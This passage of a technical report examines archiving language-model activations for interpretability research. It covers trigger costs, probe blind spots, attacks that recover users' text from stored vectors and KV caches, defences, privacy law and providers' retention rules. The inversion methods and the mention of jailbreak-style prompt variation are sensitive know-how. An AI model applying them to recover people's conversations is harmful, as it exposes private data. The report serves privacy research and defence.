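| 0.01% | 5,000 | 126 | 8.8 TB | $4,900 | $80 |
| 0.001% | 540 | 14 | 0.9 TB | $530 | $9 |

Raising the share of real cases caught from 80% to 100% would add only 10 snapshots a day and about $10 a month to the bill. The false-positive rate also determines how much work researchers do afterwards. At 0.1%, they would have to examine 1,250 snapshots to find one real case.

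Even so, the trigger finds about 800 times as many cases (r ÷ f) as a random sample of the same size. A random sample of 50,000 conversations a day would include one case every 20 days on average, while the trigger finds 40 a day.

A second stage can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose a language model reads the 50,000 flagged conversations, keeps 90% of the real cases and rejects 99% of the others. About 36 real cases and 500 false alarms would remain each day, and the storage bill would fall to about $530 a month. This works only if the mechanism leaves some trace in the text.

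It is difficult to show in advance that a trigger has a very low false-positive rate. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on 33,132 ordinary short prompts, a large set by research standards. A probe that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 0.009%, which would mean 4,500 false alarms a day in the reference deployment. But the provider can measure the rate quickly on live traffic, because nearly every flag is false when the mechanism is this rare. It can then set a daily limit on snapshots and raise the threshold until the number of flags falls within it.

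Live traffic doesn't show how many real cases the trigger misses. The 80% catch rate would come from laboratory examples and could be much too high. The attention probe in the Gemini tests caught 90% of short attacks but only 12% of long ones. If the reference trigger caught only 12% of cases in real use, it would catch 6 a day instead of 40, with no noticeable change in the bill.

### Finding only what was already suspected

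A trigger based on a suspected mechanism selects cases that resemble the ones researchers already had. If Google had used the averaging linear probe to collect cyberattacks for study, the archive would have contained almost no long prompts, and researchers might have concluded that attackers rarely write them. Kramár and colleagues discovered the probe's weakness on long prompts only because they had deliberately built long attacks.

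Tone and wording can have a similar effect. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, humour sometimes lowered the scores of high-stakes prompts, and ethical-sounding language, such as a request promoting "responsible money laundering", could make the probe fail. An archive selected with such a probe would contain too few high-stakes prompts with these features, and researchers could mistake this selection bias for a property of the mechanism they are studying.

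When a probe's score triggers the snapshot, every saved conversation has a high score, so finding the probe's direction active in all of them is not new evidence. Researchers need evidence that the trigger did not use, such as what later layers did with the signal or whether removing it on a rerun changes the reply. Retraining the probe on the cases it caught can focus it further on the kinds of cases it could already find.

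Using several kinds of trigger helps. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on attempted attacks and found that a probe and a text classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did. A provider that recorded a conversation when either fired would probably catch more varied cases, though it would also record both sets of false alarms. All these triggers still depend on someone's idea of what to look for.

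The usual remedy is to record a random sample of conversations alongside the triggered cases. The sample shows what activations from ordinary conversations look like at the same layers, so researchers can check whether a pattern in the triggered cases is unusual. Researchers can also search the sample for things they did not suspect.

Researchers need a larger sample to check how many cases the trigger misses. Storing a random 0.1% of conversations would double the storage bill and capture only one or two cases of the mechanism in 30 days. The 1% sample at one layer described earlier would include about 15. The trigger should miss about 3 of those 15 if it catches 80% of cases, and about 13 if it catches only 12%. Researchers could distinguish these two rates even with so few cases, provided they can recognise the cases without using the trigger, perhaps by searching for related SAE features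 or reading what the model did.

The provider can also sample more heavily where missed cases are most likely. It might keep every conversation above the threshold, 1% of those just below it and 0.1% of the rest. It should store the probability of selection with each snapshot, because researchers need that number to correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate how common the mechanism is.

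## Do stored activations reveal what users wrote?

Stored activations often reveal what users wrote. If a provider stores one layer's vector for every token, someone who also has the model's weights can recover much of the text, sometimes word for word. Smaller records probably reveal less, but nobody appears to have measured how much several kinds of them reveal.

Activations carry the text because the model needs it to predict the next token. To continue a letter to a doctor, for example, the model has to keep track of the symptoms, the writer and the language. Attention brings this information into each token's vector. One vector in the reference deployment has 114,688 bits, and 18 bits are enough to identify any token in Kimi K2's vocabulary, so a single vector could in principle encode more than 6,000 tokens.

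The harm from a leak depends on what an attacker can learn from it. Exact recovery gives the original tokens in order, including any password or account number. Approximate recovery gives a paraphrase, which may be enough to embarrass someone. Attribute inference gives a single fact, such as an illness, and can succeed even when the wording can't be recovered.

### A sentence from one vector

Researchers first studied how to recover text from stored vectors using text embeddings, the single vectors that search systems use to represent whole passages. In 2023, Morris and colleagues published vec2text, which guesses a text and repeatedly corrects the guess until its embedding is close to the target. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) adapted the method to newer commercial models. Ignoring capitalization and spacing, the adapted method recovered 47.4% of health-related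 instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly from their OpenAI text-embedding-3-small embeddings.

These texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, and embedding models learn to represent meaning in one vector. Activations serve a different purpose, so the success rates don't carry over directly. But an archive of one layer has a vector for every token, which gives an attacker much more information than a single vector for the whole text.

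### The injectivity argument

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation. Mathematicians call a function injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Let r(s; θ) be the final vector at the last token of prompt s, in a model with weights θ. For two prompts s and s′, the squared distance between their vectors is

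D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The proof assumes that all the model's operations are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, which makes D real-analytic too. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a vanishingly thin set, like a curve on a plane. D can't be zero everywhere, because some weights give the two prompts different vectors. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of being in the thin set, and Nikolaou and colleagues prove that ordinary training won't move them there. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all pairs of them at once.

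They also looked for counterexamples among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same last-token vector in any of the models tested. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, above the threshold of 0.000001 for counting as identical.

The theorem applies to exact real numbers and shows that two vectors differ, but not by how much. By itself, it therefore doesn't apply to stored activations that have been rounded, averaged or blurred with noise. It also doesn't directly cover Kimi K2, because that model's router switches abruptly between experts and so isn't smooth, although there is no obvious reason why this would erase the text.

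Injectivity also doesn't provide a way to find the prompt. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that typical language models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, and calls a model invertible only if someone can find a working inverse in practice.

Nikolaou and colleagues found a way to recover a prompt if an attacker has the model's weights and every token's vector at one layer. Each vector depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so their algorithm, SIPIT, can recover the tokens in order, with only one unknown at each step. It recovered every token of 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. They leave the harder problem of efficiently recovering a prompt from its last vector alone to future work.

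SIPIT also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from each of two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both with weights rounded to 4 bits. The Llama prompts took about nine minutes each. At that rate, recovering a 2,000-token conversation would take about 30 hours on one GPU and cost about $76 at the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. Reading one person's conversation this way is affordable, though reading a whole archive would be too expensive.

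A second method, from *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. Its mistakes were mostly in common function words, and it recovered content words almost perfectly. An attacker can detect errors without having the original text, because incorrect text does not reproduce the stored vectors.

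### Longer texts and larger models

Tests on 20 tokens are weak evidence about what can be recovered from a long conversation with a modern model. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. They recovered text from models with up to 70 billion parameters and from prompts of up to 4,112 tokens. When the attacker has the model's weights, their methods search for an input whose activations match the stored ones. When the attacker doesn't have the weights, they use a separate model, trained on pairs of text and activations, to translate the activations into text.

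The table shows some of their results alongside SIPIT's. The token score, or F1, combines the share of original tokens recovered with the share of recovered tokens that are correct.

| Model and layer | Has the weights? | Text | Recovered exactly | Token score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, one layer | Yes | 20 tokens | 100% | 100% | Nikolaou and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 2 of 32 | Yes | Up to 63 tokens | 53% | 88% | Dong and colleagues |
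| Llama-2-7B, layer 16 | Yes | Up to 63 tokens | 32% | 69% | Dong and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 32 | Yes | Up to 63 tokens | 4% | 56% | Dong and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 of 32 | Yes | Long mental-health messages | 0% | 98% | Dong and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, middle layer | No | 26 tokens on average | 61% | 97% | Dong and colleagues |
| Llama-3.3-70B, middle layer | No | Long mental-health messages | 2% | 91% | Dong and colleagues |

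The exact-match column understates how much leaks from long texts, because one wrong token in several hundred counts as a failure. The recovered version of one 384-token message about a family dispute had "boyfriend" in place of "friend" and some stray foreign words, but a reader could follow the whole story.

Deeper layers were generally harder to invert in Llama-2, but layer 24 gave a better token score than layer 16. Depth is not a reliable defence, because SIPIT's success on GPT-2 shows that better methods can recover text that earlier ones miss. Larger models may be easier to invert. With the same settings, an attack on mental-health messages had a token score of 88% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

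An attacker without the weights depends heavily on having training text similar to what users wrote. The translation model learned from general prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered mental-health messages nearly as well as the methods that use the weights, but on programming questions it produced no meaningful text. When Dong and colleagues used Llama-3's weights to attack a version that someone else had fine-tuned for medicine, the token score was at most 43%.

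### What a KV cache reveals

Storing the KV cache, which the serving system keeps anyway, instead of the residual stream would not protect users. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the inputs to 1,000 real chatbot conversations, drawn from a public collection, from the keys and values of a single layer. With the right weights and some known examples for calibration, their best attack reached a similarity score of at least 0.98 out of 1 on all five models tested this way, whether they used the first, middle or last layer. A simpler version of the attack took two to five seconds per layer on a model with a billion parameters.

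The attacks' success depended heavily on which weights the attacker had. When Luo and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned model using only the weights of its public base model, the best attack scored 0.89 at the first layer but 0.26 at the middle layer. When they used the weights of a separately trained model, the scores fell below 0.1, no better than guessing.

*CachePrune* (2026) describes a different kind of attack, on a live service's cache. When a service shares cached text between customers, one customer can learn about another's prompt because a matching request gets a faster reply. Such attacks need no access to stored data, so they are a reason to restrict cache sharing but not evidence about the risks of an archive.

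### What the smaller records reveal

The reduced forms described earlier save storage, but a smaller file is not necessarily a more private one.

Standardised 4-bit storage, for example, keeps most of what researchers want and probably most of the text too. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) rounded the last-token activations of Llama-3 and Qwen models. No two sampled prompts had the same vector at 8 bits, and only a few did at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. If an archive held a vector for every token, these ambiguities could usually be resolved from neighbouring tokens. SIPIT's success with 4-bit weights doesn't show whether text can be recovered from 4-bit activations, because its stored activations were not rounded.

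If a provider keeps only the last token's vector from each turn, injectivity suggests that the vector still identifies the text, but there is no known efficient way to recover the text exactly. Recovery probably gets harder as the text gets longer. In von Strauss's tests, the vectors of the prompts that were hardest to distinguish got relatively closer together as the context grew.

Averaging is harder to assess. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) averaged embeddings over groups of four tokens and added noise, and an inversion attack then failed to recover meaningful words. The experiment can't show which of the two changes stopped the attack. An average over 2,000 tokens probably hides most of the wording, but it doesn't hide lasting attributes such as a user's language, profession or illness. Linear probes still work on averages, so someone with a probe for one of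 these attributes can run it on the archive.

SAE codes are probably less safe than they look. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that SAEs are trained to produce codes with enough information to rebuild the activation. Many features also respond to particular words. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that 76% of the features in one GPT-2 SAE could each be activated by a single token. A list of active features for each token could therefore reveal much of the wording.

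Nobody appears to have published an attempt to recover text from a language model's SAE codes. The closest evidence comes from image models. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026), an attacker reconstructed images from activations with 95% of the values set to zero. On one dataset, the reconstructions scored 0.435 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.559 for full activations. When the attacker saw only which values were non-zero, the score was 0.428.

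If SAE codes behave the same way, storing only the index of each active feature, without its strength, would do little to protect privacy. This is plausible because choosing 64 features from a dictionary of 131,072 can encode about 790 bits, over forty times what it takes to identify a token.

Probe scores reveal the property the probe measures. A high score from a depression probe, stored under an account number, is a claim about that person's health even if no one can recover the text. Judging by the amount of data alone, rather than by a demonstrated attack, one score per conversation is too little to contain the wording. One 2-byte score per token might be enough, because ordinary text is predictable and an attacker with the model's weights could use the scores to rule out candidate texts.

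### Descriptions that are already text

The output of a natural language autoencoder is ordinary text, so an attacker can read it without an inversion method. This text can also stay close to the original. In the rhyme experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained a description of one activation at the end of a line about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description included a close paraphrase of that line, but also mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt.

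These descriptions can include information the user never stated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer them from context. Some of the model's inferences are wrong, as when Opus 4.6 treated people who wrote in English as Russian speakers. The autoencoder can add further mistakes, so a provider that stores the descriptions may be storing false statements about real people.

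Storing raw activations instead doesn't avoid this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained autoencoders for several open models, so anyone who obtained a suitable activation from one of those models could generate the description later.

### What noise costs the researcher

Adding random noise to activations is the most obvious defence. Dong and colleagues tested several versions on Llama-3-8B against an attacker without access to the weights. They measured how much the noise harmed the model's performance by its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives about 25%.

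Adding noise to the model's input vectors lowered its accuracy to below 40% before noticeably weakening the attack. Enough noise to stop the attack also reduced the model to guessing. Randomly setting at least 70% of each activation to zero had the same effect on accuracy, but the recovered text still had a similarity score above 70 out of 100.

They also added noise calibrated to give differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one input can change what an observer sees. Smaller values of its parameter, epsilon, protect more. With epsilon at 5,000, the model lost a little accuracy and the attack worked as well as before. That setting gives no meaningful guarantee, because it allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of e^5,000.

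MMLU accuracy is the wrong measure of cost for an archive, though. In these tests, the model had to finish its work with the noisy activations. A provider can add noise to the stored copy after the model has replied, so the user loses nothing. What matters to researchers is whether their probes still work. If n is the noise, a probe's score becomes

w · (h + n) + b = (w · h + b) + w · n.

If the added noise is independent and centred on zero, averaging over 10,000 conversations shrinks it by a factor of 100, so researchers could still measure how a common feature differs between two large groups. Averaging over the 15 cases of the rare mechanism in the 1% sample would shrink the noise by less than a factor of four, and it wouldn't help with any single case. Noise therefore does the most damage to research on rare mechanisms, which is also the research that most depends on real conversations.

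Noise can look more protective than it is, so a provider has to test it against attackers who know it is there. Dong and colleagues' weight-based attacks failed at every noise level in the differential-privacy test, but their trained translation model kept working. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026), an attack that first learns to remove the noise from text embeddings scored about two and a half times as high as vec2text on BLEU, which measures matching word sequences.

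### Rounding and projection

Coarse rounding has similar problems. Rounding to 8 bits loses little of the information researchers need, but gives users no clear protection. The badly scaled 4-bit format in Yeung's tests would remove more of the text, but it also damaged most of the SAE features. Nobody appears to have compared the loss of text with the loss of features in one experiment, so it is unknown whether some level of rounding would remove the wording and preserve the mechanism.

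Projection keeps only certain directions of the activation. If a provider keeps ten directions chosen for ten probes, each token's 7,168 numbers shrink to ten, and researchers can study only what those directions measure. A random projection to several hundred numbers is more flexible, but it probably does little to protect users' text because, like the fingerprints for checking reruns, it roughly preserves the distances that several of the attacks use to identify the right token.

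The provider could instead remove a direction linked to something sensitive, such as a diagnosis. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) takes a similarly targeted approach, letting the data's owner name the words or attributes to protect. But a model may represent the same fact in several directions. In the work on harmful intent described earlier, removing one direction left another almost intact.

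### Finding personal details with probes

Another option is to find the tokens that contain personal details and delete their activations. Goodfire built probes for Rakuten that use a model's activations to label each token as one of four kinds of personal detail or as none.

Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's customer data, so it trained the probes entirely on synthetic messages. The two companies then tested them on real messages, which varied more in format and length. Missing a personal detail was worse than flagging a harmless word, so Goodfire prioritized recall, the share of personal details that a probe finds. Probes on SAE features lost less recall on real messages than probes on raw activations did.

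The best probe had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same small model. Much of the information was evidently in the activations but hard to obtain by prompting. However, a smaller text classifier, fine-tuned for the task, matched the SAE probes' recall when a detail's exact boundaries counted and exceeded it when a partial match was enough.

Rakuten uses the probes to filter messages before further processing, so using them to clean an archive would be a new application. If a tenth of the reference deployment's conversations each contained one such detail and the probes missed 4% of them, 200,000 details would remain in each day's data. The four categories also don't cover circumstances that identify someone, such as being the only heart surgeon in a small town.

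Deleting the vectors at the tokens where private information appears may not remove that information. If a user gives a name at the 50th token of a 2,000-token conversation, attention can copy it into any of the 1,950 vectors that follow. Deleting all of those would remove most of the conversation and prevent researchers from running later layers from the stored vectors.

A provider that still has the text can replace the name with an invented one and rerun the conversation. The new activations are computed without the real name, so this is the more thorough method. But the conversation is no longer entirely natural, and the original reply may not fit the altered prompt. A study of how the model responds to personal details could lose the behavior it was meant to observe.

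### Encryption and restricted access

Encryption is the only one of these defences that keeps the activations exactly as they were. Luo and colleagues argue that standard encryption is too slow for a live KV cache, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes and must be available for every token. Their method, KV-Cloak, scrambles the cache with secret matrices and a fresh random shuffle of each block. They report that it mostly adds less than 1% to response times and reduces recovered text to noise. They show that the fresh shuffle is essential because an attacker who can submit chosen prompts and see the scrambled results can work out a fixed secret matrix.

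An archive can use standard encryption, because no user is waiting for it. But researchers have to decrypt the data to run a probe or train an SAE, and encryption then no longer protects it from them. A provider can make them work on controlled servers and let only approved results leave. Dong and colleagues recommend hardware that keeps data protected while a CPU or GPU processes it. These measures slow research, and outside researchers may be unable to check the results on the original data.

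The provider should also store the archive separately from the model weights and the text. The attacks described here needed the model's weights, the weights of a closely related model, or a set of texts paired with their activations. A thief who took only activations from a closed model would have none of these, although the provider's own staff might have all of them. If the weights leak or the company publishes them, even years later, any copy of the archive that a thief has kept becomes much easier to read.

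## What do law, contracts and retention policies allow?

No court or data protection authority appears to have ruled on whether a language model's activations are personal data. They almost certainly are when held by the company that runs the model, at least while the company can connect them to an account or recover the text from them. Privacy law lets the company keep some of them, for some purposes and for a limited time. The company's own contracts and policies are often stricter than the law, and they prevent researchers from using much business traffic.

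### Is an activation personal data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if the company or anyone else could identify them by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost and time involved.

A provider that files activation snapshots under account numbers can identify the users, and deleting the account numbers may not change that. Someone with the model's weights can often recover text from per-token vectors, and people put names, addresses and employers into their messages. If the provider still has the conversations, it can instead rerun them and look for the one whose activations match.

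Whether an activation "relates to" the user is more open to argument. A provider could argue that the vector describes the state of a machine rather than the user. The best precedent for this argument is *YS* (2014), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the legal analysis in a residence-permit file was not itself the applicant's personal data, although it contained some. But in *Nowak* (2017) the same court held that an exam candidate's answers, and the examiner's comments on them, were the candidate's personal data. The distinction in *YS* is also hard to apply to activations. An official can copy an applicant's date of birth out of a memo without the legal analysis, but nobody knows how to separate what a user wrote from what the model computed from it inside a vector.

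The closest recent ruling is *EDPS v SRB*, from September 2025. The case arose from the 2017 failure of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank (CJEU, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors, and asked for their comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, which could not link the codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments.

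In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them, according to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025). It also held that coded data are not always personal data for the recipient, since that depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. But Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) notes that the court judged the duty to tell people who their data will go to from the viewpoint of the organisation that collected the data, at the time of collection. The case arose under the regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR's definitions are identical.

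Suppose the provider in the reference deployment sends snapshots without account numbers to a university. If the researchers have neither the weights nor the text, the snapshots may not be personal data for them. They would still be personal data for the provider, which would have to tell users about the transfer. If someone later published the weights, the researchers could recover text from the snapshots, which would probably then become personal data for them too.

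The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, set out a test for anonymity in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators have to judge this case by case. The opinion does not cover activations, but by comparison they have a weaker case for being anonymous, because a snapshot comes from one conversation while a model's weights mix text from millions of people.

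The opinion gives providers a way to argue for keeping smaller records. A company could try to recover information about people from its own conversation averages or SAE codes, and document that it failed. This evidence would be most persuasive for records with no link to an account. A depression score filed under an account number is plainly personal data, and probably health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

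In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The EDPB and the EDPS urged lawmakers in February 2026 not to adopt this change. The change would mainly help recipients such as the university. A provider with the accounts, the text and the weights could identify its users, so the activations would be personal data for it under either definition.

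### What the GDPR would require

A company needs a legal basis for holding personal data. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) tells European users that the company relies partly on "legitimate interests", including research that improves its services and benefits the public. A company that relies on this basis has to weigh its interests against those of its users, who can object.

The GDPR requires a provider to specify its purposes when it collects personal data. It allows later use for scientific research if the provider adds safeguards, and its recitals count privately funded research as scientific research. A provider could therefore argue that interpretability research is compatible with the original purpose of running the service. That argument would be weaker for work that mainly helps the provider build its next product.

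Data minimisation is a harder requirement to meet, because it allows a company to hold only the data it needs for its purpose. Probe scores for a named mechanism are fairly easy to justify, and so is a small random sample at one layer. It is much harder to justify keeping activations from all 61 layers for every conversation in case someone thinks of a question later, even though unforeseen questions are the best scientific reason for storing activations.

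The provider must also delete or anonymise the data once it no longer needs them, although research can justify a longer period. Users can often demand earlier erasure. To find a particular user's snapshots, the provider has to keep the link between them and the user, which also makes the user easy to identify. The GDPR doesn't oblige a provider to keep identifiers only for this purpose.

A provider that has to erase a user's activations also has to erase any copies. A researcher may have put the activations into a training set for a probe, or into a dictionary like the one Leask and colleagues built, whose entries are real activations. The GDPR makes an exception where erasure would seriously impair research. A provider could invoke it more convincingly for a few confirmed cases of a rare mechanism than for an archive nobody has used yet.

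The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind. There, contracts and the companies' public promises do much of the work.

### What providers keep

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Longer if necessary to prevent harm |
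| Gemini apps, consumer | 18 months by default | Up to 3 years after human review |
| Gemini models on Google Cloud | No routine abuse log for most models | Up to 90 days |

The consumer figures for Claude come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. If a user allows training, Anthropic may also keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. *Updates to our consumer terms* introduced this period in 2025. It limits the period to new or resumed chats and lists safety improvements as one of its purposes. These chats are probably the best source for long studies.

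Google's default retention period for consumer chats is also fairly long, and users can change it to 3 months, 36 months or no limit. If they turn off Keep Activity or use a temporary chat, the period falls to 72 hours. During that time, Google uses the chats to reply and to protect the service and the public, but not to train its models unless the user submits feedback.

A provider may be allowed to keep a conversation but not to use it for research. Google Cloud logs a business customer's prompts only when a classifier flags them as suspicious, and uses the logs only to check whether the customer broke its rules. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic may anonymise a business customer's data for research only if the contract permits it. This condition doesn't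 apply to consumers' data.

None of these retention rules appears to mention residual-stream vectors or SAE codes, but some cover classifier scores. When a classifier flags a Claude conversation, Anthropic may keep the classifier's score for seven years and the text for two. OpenAI's *Your data* states that abuse logs may contain customer content and "metadata derived from that customer content, such as classifier outputs". Zero data retention removes the customer content. On a literal reading, the scores could stay, so a provider might be able to keep a probe's score for a conversation whose text it has to discard. A customer who signed up for zero retention might read the contract as ruling out the scores too.

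### Stored keys and values

Providers have rules for one kind of internal state, the keys and values in the KV cache. When many requests begin with the same long text, a provider can save computation by storing the keys and values for that text and reusing them. This is called prompt caching, and it means some activations remain stored after the request that produced them ends.

OpenAI says its cache stores keys and values but not tokens. OpenAI may keep them, encrypted, on storage attached to the GPU machines for up to 24 hours. Some older models also offer a cache in memory, which usually lasts 5 to 10 minutes after the last use and at most an hour. For those models, the default is the memory cache for customers with zero data retention and 24-hour storage for everyone else. But OpenAI lists 24-hour storage as a limitation on endpoints that remain eligible for zero data retention, and GPT-5.5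 rejects requests for memory-only caching. OpenAI can therefore store internal states for up to 24 hours even for customers with zero data retention.

Google's wording is stricter, since "Customer Data" in the cache includes inputs, outputs and derived data, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. On supported models, however, Google by default writes keys and values to durable storage for up to 24 hours when memory runs out. Customers whose rules forbid this have to switch it off. Anthropic holds keys and values only in memory, according to its *Prompt caching*, and deletes them soon after a minimum lifetime of five minutes or an hour.

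The industry has no settled view on whether such a cache counts as retention. *Is implicit caching prompt retention*, from OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many providers' models, argues that a cache the customer explicitly requests never counts, but treats automatic caching as an open question.

Google's definition is the most important of these details for an activation archive. If keys and values are customer data because they are derived from a customer's input, residual-stream vectors should be too. The text can be recovered from both. Some customers accept short storage of internal states for prompt caching, but they get faster and cheaper replies in return. Google promises to use the cache only to speed up the customer's own requests, so its researchers could not simply copy it into an archive.

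### Business traffic under zero data retention

Ordinary API traffic is eligible for zero data retention at Anthropic. According to the company's *API and data retention*, the arrangement does not cover consumer plans or most of Anthropic's own business apps, and Anthropic may still keep flagged content for up to two years.

In June 2026 Anthropic made a larger exception for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It now keeps their prompts and outputs for 30 days, including on other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that it does this because some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works.

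This rule increased the amount of stored business text but did little to help research. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic keeps the text "to support our safety work". That phrase might cover interpretability research, but customers who agreed to the rule were told about misuse detection.

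Businesses disliked the rule, and Anthropic and OpenAI are both developing ways to monitor traffic without holding readable text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can store the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Software looks for misuse and reports it to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until the system is ready, Anthropic is offering eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable models, according to its *Covered Models*. OpenAI's system sends the company a narrow safety signal without exposing the prompts or responses, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

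Good monitoring and good privacy may therefore leave interpretability researchers with less to work with. Customers could in principle store activations next to their text, but they would need a reason to let the provider study them, and they would have to pay for the storage. For a business with 1% of the reference deployment's traffic, storing 30 days of data would cost about $2 a month for token IDs and $8,000 a month for one layer of activations.

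### What a court can demand

A legal order can override a company's retention policy. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and on May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs that it would otherwise delete. These included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI had promised to erase within 30 days. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API traffic, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention.

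OpenAI objected, but the district judge ruled against it in June. In October 2025 the court ended OpenAI's duty to save new logs, effective September 26. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts that the newspapers had identified. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

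The dispute was about text, but the US rules on evidence are broad enough to include activations. A party can demand data stored in any medium, even if the other side must first translate it into a usable form. A provider could object that the burden of producing activations was out of proportion to their value as evidence, especially if it could produce the text instead. That objection would be much weaker if the provider had deleted the text and kept the activations.

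A court order to stop deleting data would also be expensive. If the reference deployment kept one layer's activations from all traffic for 30 days, and a court suspended deletion for 136 days, as in the OpenAI case, the archive would grow from 43 PB to about 238 PB and the monthly bill from $0.80 million to about $4.4 million. Keeping only a small sample would proportionally reduce the risk to both the provider and its users.

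### How long a question can wait

If the reference deployment kept text from all its traffic for 30 days, it would hold about 1,500 cases of the one-in-a-million mechanism at any time, or about 150 if it kept the text for 72 hours. New cases replace deleted ones as long as the model is in service and the mechanism still occurs, so researchers who think of a question late can start collecting then.

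Researchers can't do this if the behaviour has stopped. A provider may replace the model or correct the fault before anyone asks what caused it. Two months later, the ordinary conversations have been deleted, and keeping the model's weights does not recover them. If the deadline applies to confirmed cases as well, it also prevents researchers from building up a large collection, because they can never have more than about 1,500 cases at once. For a mechanism a hundred times rarer, the limit would be about 15.

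In Anthropic's ordinary API traffic, most conversations kept longer than 30 days would be there because a classifier flagged them or a user sent feedback. Researchers using them to study a mechanism's history would therefore have an unusual sample, mostly suspected misuse and complaints.

### The sample that remains

Eligible traffic is the share of conversations that law, contract and user settings allow the provider to keep and study. The companies do not publish this share. Even if it is large enough, it differs systematically from the rest of the traffic. People may choose a temporary chat because they want to discuss an illness or a legal problem, so a sample without those chats will contain too few conversations about these subjects.

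Leaving out businesses probably distorts the sample more. Suppose businesses account for 40% of the reference deployment's conversations, and only half of the consumer conversations are eligible. Eligible traffic is then 30% of the total, or 15 million conversations a day. If the mechanism is equally common everywhere, eligible traffic should include about 15 of the 50 daily cases. But if 45 of the 50 occur when businesses run agents, it should include only 2 or 3 of the 5 consumer cases. Researchers would then estimate a rate of one in six million instead of one in a million, and sampling more consumer conversations would not correct the error.

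Agent work is a likely place for such a difference. Businesses give agents long tasks, private data and tools that consumers rarely use, so some mechanisms may have little chance to operate in a chat. Retention also depends on who hosts the agent. If a customer's own software runs the agent and its tools, Anthropic can provide the model under zero data retention. If Anthropic hosts the agent, it keeps the transcripts until the customer deletes them, and OpenAI does much the same. Storing transcripts for the customer so that the agent can continue its work does not by itself give researchers permission to study them.

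Claude Code sessions from consumers who allow training are a partial substitute for business traffic, since they are real agent work. But a programmer's personal project is poor evidence of how an agent behaves when it processes insurance claims. Clio, Anthropic's system for studying conversations in aggregate, has also excluded business customers.

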